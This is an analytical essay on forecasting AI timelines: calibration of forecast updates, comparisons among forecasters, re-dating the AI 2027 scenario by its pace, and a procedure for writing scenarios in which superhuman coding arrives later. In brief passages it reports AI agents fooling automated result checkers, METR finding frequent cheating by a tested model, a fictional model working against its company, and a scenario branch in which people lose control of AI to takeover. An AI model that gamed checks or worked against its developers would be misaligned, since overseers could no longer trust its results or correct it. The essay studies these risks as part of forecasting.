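A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. None of these milestones has arrived and most of the forecast dates are still ahead, so nobody can yet score the medians this way. The five medians also share methods and evidence, so they amount to much less than five independent tests.

Changing a forecast is no fault in itself. Let *p*₀ be today's probability of some fixed event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028, and *p*₁ the probability after the next update. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of the possible values of *p*₁ is *p*₀, because anyone who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. It follows that

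average of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − average of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)

The left side measures movement, and the right side measures the fall in uncertainty. Over many questions, the two should match. A forecast that goes from 20% to 50%, back to 30% and then to 60% has squared changes adding up to 0.22, while its uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. One such case may be bad luck, but if most of a forecaster's questions looked like this, it would mean the forecaster was overreacting to news.

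Forecasters who expect their median to shift in a particular direction may not have updated enough on what they already know, though such a shift isn't always a mistake. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to be in that direction. It was, by more than a year. He may have updated too little in December, unless he also saw a small chance of a large shift toward later dates.

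The reversals show that one person's median can move by two years or more within months because of a change of model or a single report, so a one-year difference between two forecasts is small. These moves were well within the forecasters' stated uncertainty, at least until November. Lifland's December distribution gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027. If one arrives by then, it would surprise him, but it would not by itself show that his forecast was poorly calibrated.

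The AI Futures Project expects a year of new evidence to reduce uncertainty on average, but the forecast may widen if that evidence points to later dates. This is partly because slower growth in computing power and staff would make later progress take longer.

### How other forecasters compare

Most published forecasts concern milestones other than superhuman coding, and their dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for one definition of general AI and 2116 for another. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that milestone more precisely before explaining why the prediction would probably fail.

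| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Automated coder | Somewhat earlier than Lifland's mid-2030 |
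| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt first placed his forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more carefully, he found they were close to Lifland's, but earlier for the automated coder and later for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He said his views were not very stable.

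Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people who moved their forecast dates in November were making up for not moving them earlier, when the AI companies were already describing their own pace. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly. The two disagree mainly about how much of METR's report was new information and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

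*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the medians of the institute's panel, which assume that the milestone comes this century. The milestone requires AI to beat strong professionals in every occupation on the list, so a single occupation where AI lags could delay it for years after AI had taken over programming. A panel member could therefore expect an automated coder in 2028 and still forecast 2050 for the milestone.

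The panel does disagree sharply with the AI Futures Project about what follows. The project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts by the end of 2027. The panel's medians for a similar milestone are about twenty years later. The panel answered before METR published its report, but Tadepalli argues that the report has little bearing on this part of the forecast, because automating AI research may not supply the data that AI needs to master other fields.

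### Why the forecasts assume the fastest feasible pace

Since August 2026, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. Differences between its forecasters therefore reflect disagreements about the technology, not different guesses about regulation.

The condition also makes the forecasts more useful for policy. Because its model now simulates training runs, the project can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay a milestone. To do this, it needs a baseline without the limit. If the baseline included a guess at future limits, the comparison would count part of the policy's effect twice.

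A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. The project's early dates are meant to persuade companies and governments to slow down. If they do, an unconditional forecast of 2027 will turn out wrong because people believed it. A forecast conditional on no slowdown may still have been right, but nobody will be able to check it directly because the faster path won't have happened.

The condition is also ambiguous. The model's schedule for computing power reflects what companies will probably be able to build and pay for, so the "fastest feasible" date still depends on investors. If investors lost confidence in 2027 and the automated coder arrived late, the forecasters would have to decide whether to count the delay as a slowdown their condition excluded or as an error in their forecast.

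## Building a scenario in which superhuman coding arrives later

In August 2026, Lifland gave a 50% chance that no automated coder would arrive before January 2030, even without a deliberate slowdown. His forecast assigns probabilities to later years, but anyone planning for an arrival in 2032 would also want to know how capable AI will be in 2029, who will own most of the chips and how voters will feel about AI. A scenario can cover these questions together by describing one connected sequence of events with dates.

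A scenario is useful mainly because it connects forecasts to each other. For example, if AI companies earn a trillion dollars a year by 2028, their products must be good enough for customers to pay that much. The writer then has to explain why such capable AI still can't replace the companies' own programmers. Someone forecasting revenue and coding ability separately would not face that question.

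### How *AI 2027* got its date and its two endings

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to the ending. That draft was then thrown away and the writing started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The date came mostly from Kokotajlo's judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its forecast of computing power early and copied it into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast affected the spacing between milestones. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 and moved to 2028 only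 two months before publication.

By then, changing the story's date would have taken a lot of work, because the governments and rival companies in it react to AI's progress month by month. The team still considered 2027 about the most likely year, so it kept the date. Lifland's median for general AI was 2038 when drafting began and 2031 at publication, so the story never matched it. In early 2026, several newspapers mistakenly compared the story's year, which was a mode, with the new model's medians.

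The story splits in October 2027, seven months after AI becomes a superhuman coder. The *New York Times* has published a leaked memo with evidence that the company's latest model is working against it, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to keep using the model. The team first wrote the ending in which the company races on, because that seemed most plausible, and then added a more hopeful one. Lifland told AXRP that the team also added the second ending because it shows which decisions separate a good outcome from a bad one, and because a single ending might have made them look too confident.

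The endings of *AI 2027* branch on a decision, so they share the same date for superhuman coding. *AI 2027* warned that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, that progress would take until the end of 2031, but the team didn't write that version.

### A path to January 2033

Romeo Dean, who made the computing forecasts for *AI 2027*, wrote such a scenario over three Sundays. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* begins in January 2026, and the superhuman coder arrives seven years later. Dean calls it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop, though not a well-researched one.

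In this scenario, a shortage of training data slows progress. AI companies improve their products with feedback from users, and a company with 100 times as many users can collect 100 times as much feedback, so the companies race to win customers. The feedback works well for improving models at office tasks that take minutes or hours. But long, complicated programming projects produce little usable feedback, and the models don't learn to handle projects much longer than those they trained on.

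In early 2030, Dean's AI has an 80% time horizon of one working month on an extended version of METR's current tasks. On a new set of tasks that resembles real programming, its horizon is only eight hours. The first horizon is about 21 times as long as the second, close to the factor of 20 Lifland used to convert between real work and METR's tasks.

The eight-hour horizon then has to grow to a year. It doubles every eight months in 2030 and every six months in 2031, which brings it to two weeks. Three faster doublings bring it to four months by October 2032, and it then doubles every month. If it had kept doubling every six months from the end of 2031, it would have reached a year in the spring of 2034. Even this late scenario therefore relies on superexponential growth, which moves the date more than a year earlier.

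The table shows what else happens on the way.

| Period | AI | Yearly AI revenue | Chips, robots and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Popular but unreliable office and shopping products | Nearly $100 billion | |
| Late 2026 | | | China triples its spending on its own chip industry, to $120 billion a year |
| Late 2027 | User feedback becomes the scarce input | | China mass-produces its own machines for printing chips of the kind the US had in 2020 |
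| Late 2028 | Neuralese with a few recurrent steps | $1 trillion | 4% of Americans name AI as the country's most important issue |
| Late 2029 | | | About 10,000 homes in San Francisco have robots |
| Late 2030 | Teams of up to 100 cooperating agents | | |
| Early 2031 | | | China mass-produces machines for much more advanced chips |
| Late 2032 | AI does about half of the tasks in the 2024 economy | $10 trillion | China has 200 million robots and the US 40 million, and AI is the top election issue |

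In *AI 2027*, neuralese arrives in March 2027, alongside a better way of learning from solved tasks, and the resulting model is already a superhuman coder. In Dean's story, neuralese makes AI more efficient and reliable, but the superhuman coder arrives more than four years later because training data is still scarce. A scenario can therefore include an early breakthrough and still have superhuman coding arrive late.

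The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. One reader thought trillions in revenue would be more plausible if AI gradually got better at learning on the job, instead of lacking the ability until 2033. This is a good objection, because companies paying for AI across whole departments would want it to learn their procedures, and AI developers would have years and enormous budgets to work on this.

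Another reader questioned the importance of China's lead in electricity. A chip that costs $20,000 and uses a kilowatt could run almost around the clock on about $500 of solar panels and $3,600 of batteries. A lead in a resource changes the scenario only if a shortage of it would hold the other side back.

Some of Dean's dates already look late. In his scenario, AI speeds up AI research by 40% in early 2030. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the speedup there had probably passed 40% by October 2026.

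### Why Dean's story splits after the coder arrives

Dean branches on the speed of takeoff, which depends on the next method that researchers find.

In the fast branch, the superhuman coder has the research taste of a median researcher. The leading American company raises the computing power for its own research from the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million. Within a month, its AI has the research taste of the best human researchers. By April 2033, the AI has helped invent brain-like algorithms that learn from about a thousandth of the data, and by the end of the summer the company has a superintelligence.

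In the slow branch, the new method is online learning, so progress depends on what the deployed copies experience. In late 2033, AI still has worse research taste than most researchers at AI companies. A year later, AI in China reaches the top human level, and China has a superintelligence by June 2035. Dean estimates that this takeoff would take about 18 months by default, but sabotage between the two countries helps extend it to 29 months.

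The added years before the split matter because China is catching up in chips. Its quality-adjusted chip output rises from a tenth of the West's to half in the six years to early 2031. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, about 30% a year, China would catch up in the second half of 2033. The fast takeoff ends just before then, and the slow one ends almost two years after. Dean therefore has the United States win the fast branch and China win the slow one.

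Dean also expects people to have more trouble controlling AI when everything happens in a few months. In the fast branch the Americans lose control of their AI, while in the slow branch the Chinese keep control of theirs. He stresses that he doesn't consider China inherently more likely to prevent an AI takeover.

This design shows how several outcomes could depend on takeoff speed, but it leaves out plausible combinations, such as a slow takeoff with the United States ahead. After speaking to experts, Dean also came to think that Chinese chip-making machines will probably take longer than he had scheduled, and he put his schedule near his 30th percentile. A two-year delay would move the crossing to late 2035, after the slow branch has produced superintelligence.

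### Re-dating a scenario by its pace

Forecasters can also get a delayed path from an existing scenario by measuring how fast real events are moving through it. Let *s* be the date when the scenario starts, *D* the scenario's date for some event, and *v* the pace, meaning the years of scenario progress that happen in each real year. At time *t*, events have reached the scenario's date *s* + *v*(*t* − *s*). Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the new date:

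*t* = *s* + (*D* − *s*)/*v*

The AI Futures Project uses April 2025 (2025.25) as the start of *AI 2027* and January 2027 as its date for an automated coder. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 = 2027.58, or August 2027. Counting from August 2026 gives the same date. By then, events had reached the scenario's April 2026, and the remaining nearly nine months would take almost twelve at that pace.

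| Pace | Automated coder (January 2027 in the story) | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | Superintelligence (end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | January 2028 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, which gives a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project still used 65% in April and expected an automated coder in 2028 at that pace. In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%.

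These figures average very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company reached that value in June. Counting from April, this took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

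The estimated pace of progress depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged its predictions by category and got 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A pace of 84% puts the automated coder in May 2027, seven months earlier than a pace of 65% does.

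For the August grade, the project removed its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. The higher grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up.

A single pace also can't account for events that never happen, because dividing by 0.75 only delays them. In the story's "China Wakes Up" chapter, China begins nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026. The project found no sign of this by August, and China might do it later or not at all.

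The pace can also change. If algorithms account for half of AI progress and AI had made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, Anthropic's research progress multiplier would have been 2.4. The story's figure for the end of that year is 1.9. With the lowest speed-up in METR's range, the multiplier would be only about 1.5, the story's figure for early 2026. Anthropic could therefore have been well behind the story or ahead of it. If events had moved at 75% of the story's pace until August 2026 and at its full pace from then on, the automated coder would arrive in May 2027 instead of August 2027.

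### Elections, chip plants and training runs

Stretching every date by the same factor can bring together events that the original story kept apart. In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to slow down comes a year before the American presidential election of November 2028. At 75% of the story's pace, the decision moves to August 2028, in the middle of the campaign. At 65%, it moves to about the end of February 2029, a few weeks after a new president takes office. The writer then has to reconsider who makes the decision and what that person has promised voters.

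Training runs don't lengthen in proportion either. A company has no reason to train a model for longer just because AI is helping its researchers less than expected. At a pace of 65%, stretching the whole timeline uniformly would wrongly turn a six-month run into one of more than nine months.

Chip plants take years to build, and the ones under construction will open at about the same time whether coding agents improve quickly or slowly. If superhuman coding arrives later, companies can therefore have more chips when it does. If a company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as METR assumes until 2029, an 11-month delay would leave it with 2.4 times as much when its automated coder arrives. The company could then run more copies of the coder and more experiments from the first day.

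Over a longer delay, companies can't keep expanding their data centres and staff at the same rate, and this slower growth has the opposite effect. To allow for this, the AI Futures Project first set its model to reproduce the stretched takeoff without any slowdown in those inputs, then added the slowdown. At a pace of 65%, takeoff moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, starting about half a year later and lasting about two years instead of one and a half.

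If superhuman coding arrives later, the main reason to expect a slower takeoff is that the difficulties that delayed it may also slow the research that follows. But the project's calculation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and that help would shorten takeoff.

### A delay needs a cause

Stretching the whole timeline uniformly makes every step a little slower, but a real delay may come mostly from one obstacle. In the earlier example, two independent gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months. Five of the nine combinations total more than three years, and in four of those five, only one gap takes 36 months. This pattern would be weaker if the gaps were strongly correlated, but a writer should still ask which obstacle caused the delay, because the answer changes what happens during the added years.

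Superhuman coding could arrive later if the inputs to AI development, such as chips, arrive more slowly. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but adds a trade war and a depression. In the scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest maker of advanced chips, destroy their factory to prevent China from taking it. Replacements will take more than four years to build. No such invasion has happened, but one in a later year could slow AI development in the same way.

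In this scenario, AI is already slightly better than people at most computer tasks by early 2027 and has tripled the speed of research, but progress then almost stops for lack of chips. The scenario's numbers are hard to reconcile. If software efficiency would normally triple in a year and β is 0.65, research at three times the normal speed should triple it in about six months, but in the scenario the cost of computing only halves by the end of 2027.

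To slow progress in the scenario, the author also assumes that copies of one model think so much alike that thousands of them contribute only about as much as ten very fast colleagues. This assumption is technical, although the author describes the scenario's difference from *AI 2027* as mainly political. A chip shortage alone might not have stopped AI that was this close to automating research.

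**A missing breakthrough.** *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a very different delay in its Plateau scenario. Developers run out of good data. They train agents with programs that check the results, but the agents learn to fool these checkers, and every field needs a new checker. Investors lose interest. In early 2027, the leading company makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used.

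The scenario has two endings, depending on whether that attempt works. In one, the attempt brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful models that run on their own phones. In the other, it produces a reliable agent. Four months later, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. Neither ending leads to an intelligence explosion by 2029.

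Some of the scenario's premises no longer fit the evidence. In 2026, AI agents finished software projects that would have taken people months, at least where a program could check the work. The premise that AIs can fool such checks is better supported, since METR found frequent cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A version of Plateau written now would have to make hard-to-check work the obstacle.

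CFG built its set of scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, such as an all-out AI race between the United States and China in a world where AI hasn't automated research. It grouped the rest into about ten types.

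The method is good at finding contradictions but less suited to explaining a delay. CFG's original list of 25 factors included a data shortage, an economic crisis and a chip shortage. CFG left these out of the final nine because they act mainly through other factors, such as whether AI automates research. The method can therefore group together scenarios in which AI doesn't automate research, even if companies have idle chips in one and no chips in another.

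In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and put them in data centres that both can inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities during the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of the greatest human experts.

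Most of this delay comes after AI can program at least as well as people, so we can infer little about the date of superhuman coding from the delay in superintelligence. The slowdown can't last indefinitely, because treaties break down, and better chips and algorithms eventually make dangerous AI possible on hardware that inspectors would miss. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips might use them to start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

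The AI Futures Project's distributions now exclude a deliberate slowdown, so a scenario writer who takes an arrival date of 2032 from one of them has to attribute the delay to a technical or economic cause.

| Cause of the delay | The years before superhuman coding | Takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slower inputs | Capable AI, with too few chips to run or improve it | Probably slow until the supply of chips recovers |
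| Missing breakthrough | Many chips and products, but AI still depends on engineers | Slow if the new method needs years of data, fast if it can use all the existing chips at once |
| Political slowdown | Governments hold AI below an agreed ceiling | At the pace the governments allow, or very fast if the agreement collapses |

The middle row is the main exception to the rule that a later superhuman coder brings a slower takeoff. In Dean's fast branch, seven years of building data centres have provided so many chips that a much better algorithm produces superintelligence within months. Byrnes's view that a brain-like method would advance abruptly leads to a similar scenario.

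### Detail and surprise

Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten important events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI develops in *AI 2027*, and those goals are only one of the story's assumptions. Yet added detail may make a scenario seem more likely to readers. Lifland noted that a scenario makes the future seem more real than an abstract argument does, which was part of its appeal to the team.

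A fair test compares a scenario with others of equal detail. For an early workshop, the *AI 2027* team asked participants to imagine a critic who complains that their scenario makes too many unjustified assumptions. If the writer asks which change, other than removing content, would make the scenario more plausible, the critic should have no answer.

Passing this test at every step can still produce a bad scenario. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always picks the most likely outcome never includes a surprise. Yet the chance of at least one surprise within a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31%. It is 63% over the 33 months that *AI 2027* covers through the end of 2027, and 92% over the 84 months before Dean's superhuman coder, with an average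 of 2.5 surprises in those 84 months.

Leaving out surprises therefore weakens a delayed scenario more than an early one, because the delayed scenario covers more years. Dean's path from 2026 to 2032 has steady economic growth and no recession or war. Seven quiet years in a row are less plausible than any one of them. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises too, though critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

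Giving every obstacle its most likely length will also usually put superhuman coding well before the median date, because an obstacle's most likely length can be far shorter than its median, as in Lifland's estimate for missing feedback.

### How to build a delayed branch

Dean's advice on writing scenarios and the problems above suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose a date and record what it assumes.** Take a late point from a forecast, such as the 70th percentile for an automated coder, and note whether that forecast allows for a political slowdown.
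2. **Choose the main cause of the delay.** Check it against what AI can already do, and write down what evidence would rule it out.
3. **Extend a few broad trends.** Dean likes revenue best, followed by training compute. Mark two or three milestones for each trend on one timeline, and check that they are compatible with the cause. A funding crisis, for example, should lower both revenue and the supply of chips.
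4. **Add the fixed dates and durations.** These include elections, the time it takes to build a chip plant and the length of a training run.
5. **Write forward in stages.** For each stage, describe what AI can do and why the company still employs programmers. Add developments such as Chinese chip-making only where the extra time changes who is ahead. If the story misses the target year, either revise an assumption or accept the new date, as the workshop's instructions allowed.
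6. **Draw the surprises at random.** List possible shocks in both directions with a yearly chance for each, and roll dice for every year. Keep the results even if they spoil the plot, then rewrite the stages that follow.
7. **Branch after coding is automated.** Dean suggests one branch at the 30th percentile of takeoff speed and another at the 70th. Work out separately for each branch who has the most chips and who makes the decisions.
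8. **Grade the story every six months.** Re-date the remaining events if the story is merely running fast or slow. If the cause of the delay has disappeared, go back to step 2.
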